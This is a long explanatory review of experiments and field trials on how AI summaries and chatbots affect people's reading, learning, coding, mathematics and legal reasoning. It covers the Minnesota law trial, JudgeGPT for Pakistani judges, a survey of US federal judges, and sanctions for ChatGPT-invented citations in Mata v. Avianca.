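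In several of these experiments, participants wrote advice on the topic afterwards. In one, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the subject. They found advice based on AI answers less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). These ratings do not depend on the writers' opinion of their own knowledge, which could mislead because people who had put less effort into learning might say they knew less even if they knew just as much.

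Yun explained in a statement from his university, NMSU, that web search makes people formulate queries, compare sources and combine what they find, while an AI system does all this for them. A person who opens four web pages on a subject may find conflicting claims and have to decide which to believe. A single AI answer may not show the conflict.

The experiments provide less evidence about close reading than the others do, because there was no set text on which to test people's understanding. Weak advice could also reflect low motivation rather than poor understanding. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants probably took part mainly for the payment, which did not depend on the quality of their advice. People who need the knowledge for their own decisions might work harder with either tool.

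### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Kreijkes and colleagues compared AI with note-taking, which is itself very effective, whereas Zhi and colleagues compared it with no help at all. A pupil could easily understand a passage better with a chatbot than without one, yet not as well as if she had taken notes. AI would then appear harmful in the first experiment and beneficial in the second, and both results would be correct.

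Whether people still read the source appears to matter more. Of the four tools that Etkin and colleagues tested, only the one that removed the passage clearly lowered the average score. The experiments with more favourable results also made it hard to avoid the source. Zhi and colleagues showed everyone the poem alone before any AI interpretation appeared, and Joshi and Vogel made people select the text for their comments. Outside an experiment, nobody makes people read the source. Someone who asks for a summary of a 60-page report and never opens the report is in the same position as Etkin's participants who had only the summary, except that the summary leaves out far more.

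The experiments used short texts, which limits what we can conclude about longer ones. The history passages had fewer than 400 words and the documents with margin notes had about 500, so participants could read the whole source in a few minutes. Without a summary, people may only skim a long report, and a good summary could well be better than skimming, but none of these experiments tested that.

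The results also depend on which questions are on the test. The summary of the storage contract, for example, left out the word "solely". Someone who has read only the summary will answer correctly when asked who must compensate whom, but will be confidently wrong when asked what happens if both sides are at fault. A study with only the first kind of question would make the summary seem as good as the contract.

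This probably accounts for part of the loss in Etkin's experiment, since admissions tests ask about details as well as main ideas. It does not explain the results of Kreijkes and colleagues, where the chatbot users had the passage in front of them and did worse than note-takers on both literal and comprehension questions. The gap was almost as large on the comprehension questions, where it should have nearly closed if AI helped people grasp the overall meaning at the expense of detail. The chatbot users seem to have done worse because they did less with the text, which affects what people remember of its meaning as well as its wording.

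The evidence on which readers benefit is not clear. Etkin's more reliable analysis suggests that summaries do not help weaker readers, although a chatbot that asks them questions may. In the poetry experiment, AI improved the work of both experienced and inexperienced readers. In Chan and colleagues' study, participants understood medical research better from a chatbot's summaries than from expert-written ones, and neither education, health literacy nor familiarity with the topic predicted who gained. With only 50 participants, however, the study could have missed a real difference.

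It would still make sense for strong readers to lose the most when a summary replaces the source. A weak reader may miss a qualification such as "solely" even when reading the full contract, so she loses little if the summary omits it. A strong reader would have noticed the word in the contract, so she loses more.

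## Whether people read worse once the AI is taken away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and four colleagues let people practise reading with or without AI, then tested everyone on new texts without it. Those who had just used AI read worse than those who had not. Other experiments have instead tested knowledge of a topic, a programming tool or a branch of mathematics, and at least one found a lasting benefit from AI.

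### A reading test straight after losing the AI

Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 201 Americans online for a session of about 13 minutes. Each multiple-choice question came with two short texts on one subject, taken from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Everyone first answered one question without help. The researchers then gave 104 randomly chosen people five questions with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the texts, the question and the answer choices. The other 97 answered the same five questions with only general test-taking tips in the sidebar. Finally, both groups answered three new questions without the sidebar.

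In one of those three, an analyst's model predicts that a new bus lane will lengthen most people's journeys in the first year. The second text describes two economists who find that such lanes make travel more reliable once drivers and traffic signals have adjusted, which takes several years. Readers have to choose how the economists would respond to the analyst, and the right answer is that they would urge her to check whether the delays last. Choosing it takes close reading on a small scale, because the reader has to notice that the analyst's result covers only one year and reject an option in which the economists claim that North American cities are different, which they never say.

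The researchers excluded 33 people who failed an attention check or got the first question wrong. The table shows how the rest did on the final three questions, along with the results of two experiments on fractions that followed the same plan.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
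| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

In the reading experiment, the effect size was 0.42 both for solving fewer questions and for skipping more. The experiment had few participants, so the estimate is rough, and the true effect on solving could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.73.

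A question counted as skipped if someone pressed the skip button or answered within five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts. If skipped questions count as unsolved, people who had lost the AI solved about 83% of the questions they attempted, and people who never had it solved about 90%. By this rough calculation, skipping accounts for about half of the overall gap between the groups. Part of the rest may also reflect low effort, since someone who skimmed for ten seconds and guessed counts as having attempted the question.

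Everyone in the analysis had answered a similar question correctly a few minutes earlier. A short chatbot session can hardly have removed an ability that takes years to build, so the result looks more like a lack of engagement or practice than deskilling.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

The first fraction experiment had a flaw that probably inflated the gap. The researchers wanted to exclude people who could not do fractions, so they dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But people in the AI group could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore kept many people who were bad at fractions, while similar people were removed from the group without AI.

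In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before anyone had AI, and excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, an effect size of 0.20, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

The reading experiment also screened people before they had AI, so it avoids the original flaw. The gap barely changed when the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group. But the experiment had only one screening question and the fewest participants of the three experiments. If reading and arithmetic respond to AI in the same way, the larger fraction experiment suggests that the true effect on reading is nearer 0.2 than 0.4.

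After the second fraction experiment, participants reported how they had used the AI. Their scores on the final problems, which they worked on without it, varied widely.

| Use of the AI during practice | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

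People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI, while the majority, who asked for answers, did much worse. All four groups scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start, which suggests that they were about equally able.

But people who had the AI and ignored it did much better than people who never had it, and they can't have learned fractions from an AI they didn't use. They were probably more motivated or more able in ways that three easy problems did not reveal. Likewise, people who asked for answers may have been less willing to work from the start. As in the poetry experiment, participants chose how to use the AI, so the table cannot show how much of the harm came from asking for answers.

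### Why people did worse

Grace Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that AI shifts people's sense of how long a task should take. Someone who has just received five answers within seconds may find a minute of reading slow and give up sooner. Each use of AI would then make the next one more tempting. The other is that AI removes the struggle through which people learn the material and what they can do. A reader who has never worked through a hard passage alone does not know that she can, so she has less reason to persist. The experiments tested neither explanation directly.

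Ordinary practice could explain much of the result. Before the reading test, people without AI had worked through five questions, most of them about how the people in the second text would respond to the first. The test questions followed the same pattern. In the fraction experiments, one of the three test problems had already appeared during practice. People who let GPT-5 answer for them missed this preparation.

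To separate missed practice from a change in people's willingness to work, the researchers would have needed a third group that spent the same time on something unrelated. If that group had done as badly as the AI users, missed practice would explain the whole gap. The answer matters less for a pupil who lets AI do her exercises, because she loses practice she needs either way. It matters more for an experienced lawyer, who loses little by missing five exercises but whose work would suffer from a lasting reluctance to read.

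The conditions also made it easy to give up. Nobody's payment depended on correct answers. The instructions encouraged only the group without AI to take their time, which may explain some of the difference in effort. The AI also gave complete answers on request. Because the test came immediately, the experiments cannot show whether the reluctance fades within an hour or builds up with daily use.

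### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested students on the day they used AI and again a week later. They gave each of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States a topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing), an introductory text of about 1,300 words, and up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay. They chose at random who could use AI, and staff watched to make sure the others did not. About two-thirds of the students allowed to use AI did so, almost always ChatGPT.

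Students took a multiple-choice test without AI straight afterwards. Those who had not had access to AI earlier averaged 56.3%, and access raised scores by 6.7 percentage points. A week later, the average without access had fallen to 49.5%, and students who had been allowed AI still scored 5.1 points higher. The effect size was 0.27 both times. These figures include students who had access but never used it, so the effect on those who did use it was probably larger.

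Some of the gain on the first test came from students breaking the rules. Those who had been allowed AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to do so during that test, perhaps because the chatbot was still open in their browser. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking explains at most about a third of the gain.

Students with access to AI wrote essays of about the same quality as students without it. A week later, everyone wrote without AI on a new question about the same topic, and the students who had previously had access scored about 0.4 points higher on ten-point scales for style and for relevance to the question. Their scores for accuracy and use of evidence, which matter more for close reading, were also higher, but those differences could be due to chance.

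Contractor and Reyes attribute the gains partly to a change in how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with access to AI spent less of that time writing and about a minute and a half more reading and searching. Such a small shift is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Students with access also enjoyed the work more, and they used ChatGPT most often to explain concepts.

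Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort ChatGPT users by their chat logs. About half had mostly asked for explanations, and about a third had mostly had ChatGPT do the work, such as drafting the essay. Students who delegated the work handed in clearly better essays than students who had no access, with an effect size of 0.54. A week later, this advantage was gone. On the later knowledge test, the effect size was 0.29 for students who had asked for explanations and 0.19 for those who had delegated the work. With only a few dozen students in each group, that difference is too small to conclude that explanations worked better.

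The experiment measured what students knew about a topic rather than how well they read a new text, so it does not contradict the results on reading.

### Reading code and solving mathematics problems

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a kind of reading, because some of their quiz questions required programmers to work out what a piece of code does. The 52 participants had more than a year's experience with the programming language Python. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half also had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took the quiz, which was on Trio, without AI.

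The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme Shen took part in. The effect size was 0.74, much larger than in the reading experiment. AI did not save a significant amount of time either, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

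The gap in quiz scores was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on debugging, which means finding and explaining errors. Shen and Tamkin expected this because both groups had read code during the tasks, but people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Similarly, someone who delegates close reading might still be able to follow a contract but be worse at seeing where an interpretation of it goes wrong. That comparison is speculative, since the experiment involved only code and the researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance.

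Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people in the AI group had worked. The six patterns they found had very different results.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
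| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who kept asking the AI to find their mistakes took the longest and scored lowest, so spending more time did not by itself protect their learning. People who asked only about concepts made many errors but corrected them themselves, and they scored about as well as people without AI. The groups were tiny, and people again chose their own approach.

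Online experiments can have trouble keeping participants from using AI, as the pilot studies for this trial showed. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. In the reading experiment, Grace Liu and colleagues relied on asking people not to use other AI tools. Some of the readers who were meant to be unaided may therefore have had help, which could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it was.

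The best evidence comparing answers with hints comes from a school mathematics experiment that assigned the type of help at random (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). It involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised and took an exam without AI or books. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutor version of it that gave hints but not answers.

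The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. Pupils who had practised with the tutor version scored about the same as those who had never had AI, despite their much higher practice grades.

Teachers had supplied the tutor version with correct solutions, so the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how they helped. An earlier draft of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines whether mistakes by the ordinary chatbot caused the harm. The pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Most of its mistakes were errors of reasoning, but making one on a practice problem did not significantly increase the harm on the matching exam problem. The researchers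 conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not believe they had learned less than the others.

In a later experiment, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some of them could ask an AI for help, which was made either easy or hard to get. Their rate of reward in the game rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when help was hard to get and by 1.32 when it was easy to get. This fits the idea that people learn less when they ask for more help, but the difference between the group without AI and the group with easy access to it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

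### What separates the gains from the losses

How well people do without the AI depends a lot on whether the final test repeats work that the AI could do during practice. In the experiments with clear losses, people had to answer reading questions, calculate with fractions, find faults in code or solve mathematics problems, and the AI could have done the same kind of work for them just before. The knowledge test at Middlebury mostly covered facts and concepts, which people can learn from an AI's explanation, whereas they generally have to practise a skill to acquire it. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, draws a similar distinction between performance and learning in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, where he says AI users are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

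Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was a positive 0.18, and the losses often came from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for the learner. But in their own study, students who had ChatGPT do the work wrote essays a week later that were no worse than those of students who had never had AI. Undergraduates have already written many essays, though, so letting AI help with one may do little to weaken their writing.

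Asking for explanations seems safer than asking for answers in every experiment that compared the two. Only Bastani and colleagues assigned the kind of help at random, and they found that hints prevented harm but added no benefit. In reading, a hint might point someone to the sentence in a contract that limits who pays, while telling them what the sentence means would leave them nothing to work out. No experiment has compared these two kinds of help and then tested people on a new text without AI.

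What people do with the time AI saves also matters. At Middlebury, students could not leave early, so they had little reason to rush, and they used some of the time they would have spent writing to read. In the reading experiment, people earned the same amount however quickly they finished. Contractor and Reyes stress that students outside a laboratory often use AI to spend less time on their work, and do not claim that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

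Rewards for good work probably matter too, but they do not explain everything. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, an incentive the online readers lacked. But the Turkish pupils still did worse after using the ordinary chatbot, even though their results counted towards their school grades.

Most of the results showing harm come from tests taken within minutes of losing the AI, while the Middlebury gains were still there after a week. This difference in timing explains at most part of the contrast, because the Middlebury students were already ahead on the first day. A delay would matter more for persistence. If people skip questions because reading feels slow just after using a chatbot, a night's sleep might restore their patience, but nobody has tested this.

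### Effects over months

No known study has followed people for a school term or longer and then tested how well they read unfamiliar texts without AI. The closest evidence comes from school subjects as a whole and from mathematics.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county. The students reported when they started using AI, and the researchers compared the change in each user's results with the change among students who never started. Within six months, homework scores rose by 18% and the time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. High school and college entrance exam results also fell by about a fifth, but that decline took about two years to develop fully, which a short experiment would miss.

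The losses occurred mainly among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests they were outsourcing it. As at Middlebury, AI did little or no harm when people put in the same time: AI users who spent as much time on homework as other students got similar exam scores.

The comparison assumes that, without AI, users' results would have changed in the same way as those of students who never took it up. That is uncertain because, as with the PISA results, a loss of interest in school could explain both the AI use and the lower marks. By the end, about 80% of students used AI, so those who never did may have been unusual in other ways. The estimated loss is also very large. The more common measure halves it, but the effect size for monthly exams is still about 0.7, whereas Contractor and Reyes cite a median of 0.10 across 747 trials of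 educational programmes. AI may well have lowered these students' results, but probably by less than estimated.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students by Rismanchian and colleagues, addresses one of these problems by comparing types of question. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems in supervised exams but better on them when unsupervised. They did no worse on graphing problems, which are harder to hand over to a chatbot. A general decline in ability or effort should have affected both types. The researchers could not see whether students used AI, although it is hard to think of another explanation for the pattern.

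Of the subjects in the Chinese study, Chinese, the students' own language, is the closest to reading. It had the smallest loss, at 9%, compared with 17% for English and 27% for social sciences such as politics and geography. Students reported using AI for Chinese about as often as for politics and geography, so less use of AI does not fully explain the smaller loss. They may depend less on homework to read well in a language they use all day. The exam scores also combine reading with writing and other skills, so the loss in reading alone could be more than 9%, or zero.

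## What happens when law students, lawyers and judges use AI to read

Lawyers read closely for a living, and law is one of the few professions in which researchers have tested AI on realistic reading tasks. The early trials measured only how AI affected people's work while they were using it. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4, then graded their work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

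Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Using o1-preview deepened people's analysis, and using Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to their work. Neither trial could show how well people understood the law without the AI.

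Daniel Schwarcz, a University of Minnesota law professor who worked on both trials, thinks the most important risk of AI is that it could damage lawyers' judgment and development. He explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he knew of little evidence about this risk, so he and three colleagues designed a trial to test for it.

### The Minnesota trial

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz ran the trial in autumn 2025 and published it as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). About 100 second- and third-year law students spent three hours playing junior lawyers at a firm. A partner had asked them about servitudes on personal property, restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it. The researchers chose the subject because it would be unfamiliar.

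The students completed four tasks in order. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, gives the details.

| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo that combines five sources into one legal rule | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions, closed book | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
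| Write a memo that applies the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

The first task required close reading of 12 pages of sources, fewer than 5,000 words in all, for a memo of about 750 words. The partner wanted the elements of the rule, its exceptions and an account of how they fit together, and warned the students not to "merely summarize the sources". For the third task, the students had to find the strengths and weaknesses in the client's position, recommend arguments and rebut the other side's.

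Before collecting any data, the researchers preregistered their main prediction that students who had used AI on the first memo would do worse on the second, because they would have engaged less with the sources. Schwarcz thought these students would be "at sea" once the AI was gone.

As expected, students with AI wrote better first memos, by 50% to 70% according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, and finished in about 61 minutes on average, compared with 69 for the others. Contrary to the main prediction, the early AI users understood the legal principles no worse in the closed-book test and wrote better second memos than the comparison group. Neither group had AI for the test or the second memo.

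This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can help people with close reading even after they stop using it, at least for an hour or two. But it only concerns their understanding of the sources at hand, because the second memo added new facts but no new law, and the students never had to read an unfamiliar judgment on their own. In the reading experiment by Grace Liu and colleagues, people did worse on new texts after using AI. Both results could be right if AI explains a particular text well but gives people less practice at reading the next one.

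### Why the early AI users did better

The researchers used a statistical check called mediation analysis to look for the source of the advantage. After they adjusted the second memo's scores for the quality of each student's first memo, students who had used AI did about as well as those who hadn't. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped students understand the rules, and that they then applied this understanding to the client's problem.

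Another possible explanation is that the students could consult their first memo while they wrote the second. A student whose first memo explained the rule clearly, thanks to Gemini's help, could apply it better than one whose memo was muddled, even if both understood the sources equally well. Adjusting for the quality of the first memo would make the advantage disappear in this case too. The check shows that the benefit came through the first memo, but not whether students had learned the rule or were looking it up in the memo.

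The closed-book test is more useful here because the students had to answer from memory. AI use reportedly did no harm on that test, which is a weaker finding than the gain on the second memo. Six questions are too few to detect a modest difference between two groups of about 50 people. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI seriously damaged the students' understanding, but less reason to think AI improved it.

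The distinction may not matter much when a lawyer advises a client in writing, because she normally has her notes, and better notes lead to better advice. It matters in a courtroom or a meeting, where somebody may ask about an exception the notes don't cover. Schwarcz hopes AI will make junior lawyers better in those situations, but the trial did not include any.

### Time pressure and scripted use

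In an exchange under *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader objected that the students had only 75 minutes to read the sources and write the memo. The reader argued that AI would naturally beat a hurried human reading, and that the useful comparison would be with people who had read the sources properly.

Schwarcz replied that the team had tested the time limit in advance and found it adequate. The comparison group used an average of 69.46 of the 75 minutes, and the students earned more if they did well, so they had a reason to use the time. The researchers also had no motive to rush people, because they had predicted that unaided reading would do better, and a deadline too short for unaided reading would have spoiled the test. But he acknowledged that they could not tell how long anyone spent reading rather than writing.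 He added that they had meant time to be a factor, because lawyers often work to tight deadlines.

Schwarcz takes the 69-minute average as a sign that the students had enough time, but an average so close to the limit also suggests that many of them used all of it and would have welcomed more. At an ordinary reading speed, 5,000 words take 20 to 25 minutes. That leaves enough time to read everything once and write 750 words, but not much to go back and compare the wording of different sources, which is how readers tend to find exceptions and conflicts. The students with AI finished with about 14 minutes to spare. The comparison group might have caught up if they had been given a whole afternoon.

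The other main objection is that the researchers told the students to read the sources as well as use AI. The students were to upload the sources and ask Gemini for a synthesis of the rule, then read the sources themselves, check the synthesis against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear or missing. Someone who follows these instructions delegates the first draft but still does a good deal of the reading, so the trial provides little evidence about students who upload 12 pages and copy the answer without reading the sources.

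Schwarcz accepts this. In the same exchange, he called the strict division into steps the most artificial feature of the trial, more so than the time limit. Partners don't usually supply the sources or explain how to use AI. He thinks the structure may be one reason AI helped, and that a different design could well have produced the harm the team predicted.

*Law or Flaw* (2026), a smaller experiment by Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, points the same way. The researchers randomly assigned criminal justice undergraduates to read either an excerpt from a real court decision or an AI summary of it, and asked everyone the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer correctly or in full because it left out details and nuances. Like the people in Etkin's experiment who read only a summary, these students did not have the source, whereas the Minnesota students had both the source and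 the AI, and instructions to compare them.

The Minnesota result is harder to reconcile with an essay that Schwarcz published with other colleagues a month later. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers often struggle to gain a deep understanding of AI answers about complex or unfamiliar legal issues, which makes it hard to judge the answers or use them to advise a client. They think the problem is worst for junior lawyers. Yet the Minnesota students coped well, even though they were more junior than that and the subject was new to them.

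The amount of material may explain the difference. A student can check an AI's account of five short sources within an hour. A lawyer who asks a research tool an open question gets an answer based on judgments she did not choose and may never have seen, and each judgment is perhaps 40 pages long. She could understand the whole answer and still not know which of its claims were in dispute.

Another commenter on the blog distinguished between two types of work. Combining sources into a rule and applying it to facts have a fairly definite end point. Advising a client on a complicated and emotional dispute is open-ended, because the lawyer has to work out what the problem is before she knows which law to read. Good results on the first type of work may not carry over to the second.

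Schwarcz remains cautious about beginners and bans AI in his first-year courses. He expects students to forget most of the law he teaches and wants them to keep the ability to learn it. He says there are still no data on how years of AI use affect that ability. According to the paper, lawyers who never learn "to sit with a hard question" may fail to develop skills that a three-hour trial could not measure.

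### When AI made good work worse

For the last task, all the students had 20 minutes to improve their second memo with Gemini. The weak memos got better, but the strongest got modestly worse. The researchers had expected every memo to improve, and the weak ones to improve most. The students' scores moved closer together, but their ranking stayed mostly the same.

Schwarcz speculates that by this point the students were tired and short of time, and deferred to the AI too easily. They may not have noticed when it made small changes to their wording that left the meaning vaguer, because writers who know what they meant tend to see it in the text even when it isn't there. In a memo on the storage contract, for example, a student might accept "loss caused by negligence" as a smoother version of "loss arising solely from negligence" and so misstate when the warehouse has to pay.

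If he is right, the students failed to read their own work closely. They knew the subject and had both the original and the revision. They lacked only time and energy, which suggests that the ability to check an AI's wording does little for someone too tired to use it.

No group revised its memos without AI, so fatigue, rather than AI, might explain why good memos got worse. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the pattern, as in Etkin's experiment, since some of the top memos will have ranked high partly because they were graded generously.

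Earlier trials give mixed support to the idea that AI makes strong work worse. Schwarcz recalls the same levelling with GPT-4, which helped weaker students and harmed some of the better ones. But in the trial of o1-preview and Vincent AI, the strong performers gained as well. He thinks the task may matter more than the model, because people revising a careful text have more to lose than people starting from nothing.

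Based on this result, the researchers advise lawyers not to rely on AI when they are exhausted or close to a deadline, which is also when they are most tempted to use it.

### Judges in Pakistan

Schwarcz would like to repeat the Minnesota trial with experienced lawyers, who he suspects would benefit more from AI and face less risk, but paying 100 of them for three hours is expensive. The largest trial with working professionals involved judges and had a different aim.

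Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) built JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for Pakistan's trial courts. These courts are badly overstretched. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and the average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, retrieves passages from about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

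The 1,559 judges who took part make up about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it in their work
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 judges got the general course without JudgeGPT

The course on JudgeGPT greatly increased how much judges used the tool. Judges who took the course logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts among judges who had the tool but took only the general course.

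In a typical district, about a fifth of the judges had JudgeGPT and the matching course. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts there resolved 6.3% more cases than they would have without either, or 1,848 extra cases a year. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1%.

The estimate is indirect despite the random assignment, because court records exist only for whole districts and the researchers could not count how many cases each judge closed. Instead, they compared changes in districts with many trained judges and districts with few, using one year of results after the first group's training. The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved roughly 30% more cases, even though they logged in only about three times a fortnight. Some of the gain may have come from the training itself or from other changes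 in those districts.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, it does not measure how well the judges read. Nobody tested them on a case file without JudgeGPT. A judge might close more cases because the tool helps her write up decisions she has already reached, or because she reads less of each file. The court records would look the same in both cases.

The figures on appeals rule out only a collapse in quality. Litigants appeal if they think they can win and can afford to try, and they may not know that the judge skipped a witness statement. The small fall in appeals was not statistically significant after the researchers' strictest corrections. Their data cover only appeals within the trial-court system, and higher courts will take years to reverse or uphold enough of the decisions for a comparison.

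Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the courses. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the matching course, and in 42% for judges with neither. Two Pakistani lawyers reviewed a sample and agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But these results again reflect assisted performance. A detection program classified more of the text in the later opinions as AI-written, so the comparison partly measures how well GPT-4 writes.

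The chat logs show more clearly what the judges delegated. In nearly 60% of prompts, they asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided the result and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they handed over some of the judging, for example by asking what the right decision was or having JudgeGPT supply the reasoning with little input from them.

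The course encouraged judges to use AI for polishing text and summarising, which it presented as safer than open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is hard to catch. This advice is sensible for avoiding invented law, because the model works from a document the judge has supplied, but it is more doubtful for reading, because a summary of a case file can leave out the one sentence in a statement that contradicts the rest.

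### What American federal judges use AI for

American federal judges appear to use AI more sparingly. Anika Jaitley and four colleagues, one of them a federal judge, emailed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal judges and received 112 replies (beSpacific, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*). More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

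The table shows what they used it for, with figures from Practice Source's *Lawsites Report*.

| Use | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Drafting letters, emails or articles | 7.3% |
| Preparing timelines of a case | 5.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions or other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions or other filed documents | 1.8% |

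Judges prefer to use AI for reading rather than for writing that carries their name. About 17 used it to review documents, but only about two had it draft orders or opinions. This is understandable, because a judge answers publicly for the words of an opinion, while nobody sees how she read the file. But a misreading of the file can still end up in an opinion she wrote entirely herself.

Legal research was the most common use, though the Pakistani course tried to steer judges away from using AI for open-ended research questions. The American judges mostly used specialised legal tools rather than general chatbots, which should reduce the number of invented cases, but Magesh and colleagues found in 2024 that such tools still misdescribed real ones. "Legal research" can mean searching for cases or asking AI to explain them, so we cannot tell from the 30% figure how many judges delegated reading.

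The survey is small. Reed Smith's *Live from Judicial Orbit*, a law firm's commentary, puts the margin of error at about nine percentage points and notes that only six appeal judges replied. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to answer. In addition, judges have long relied on law clerks, who are usually recent graduates, to summarise briefs and records. An AI summary may therefore replace a clerk's memo rather than the judge's own reading, in which case the clerk loses practice in reading.

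### Sanctions for sources that nobody read

Courts have punished lawyers for AI errors since 2023, and these cases are evidence that some lawyers file documents without reading the sources they cite. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a passenger's lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel pointed out at a hearing that one of the fake decisions began as a claim over a death and turned into a man's complaint about missing a flight. In his order, he called its legal analysis "gibberish" and fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

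Anyone who read that text with moderate care would have noticed, without a legal database, that the claim changed halfway through. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT had practised for about 30 years, and he told the court that he had not realised it could make up cases. He evidently trusted the text, which is enough to explain why he missed the problem. A few months of access to a chatbot is unlikely to have destroyed his ability to notice such a change.

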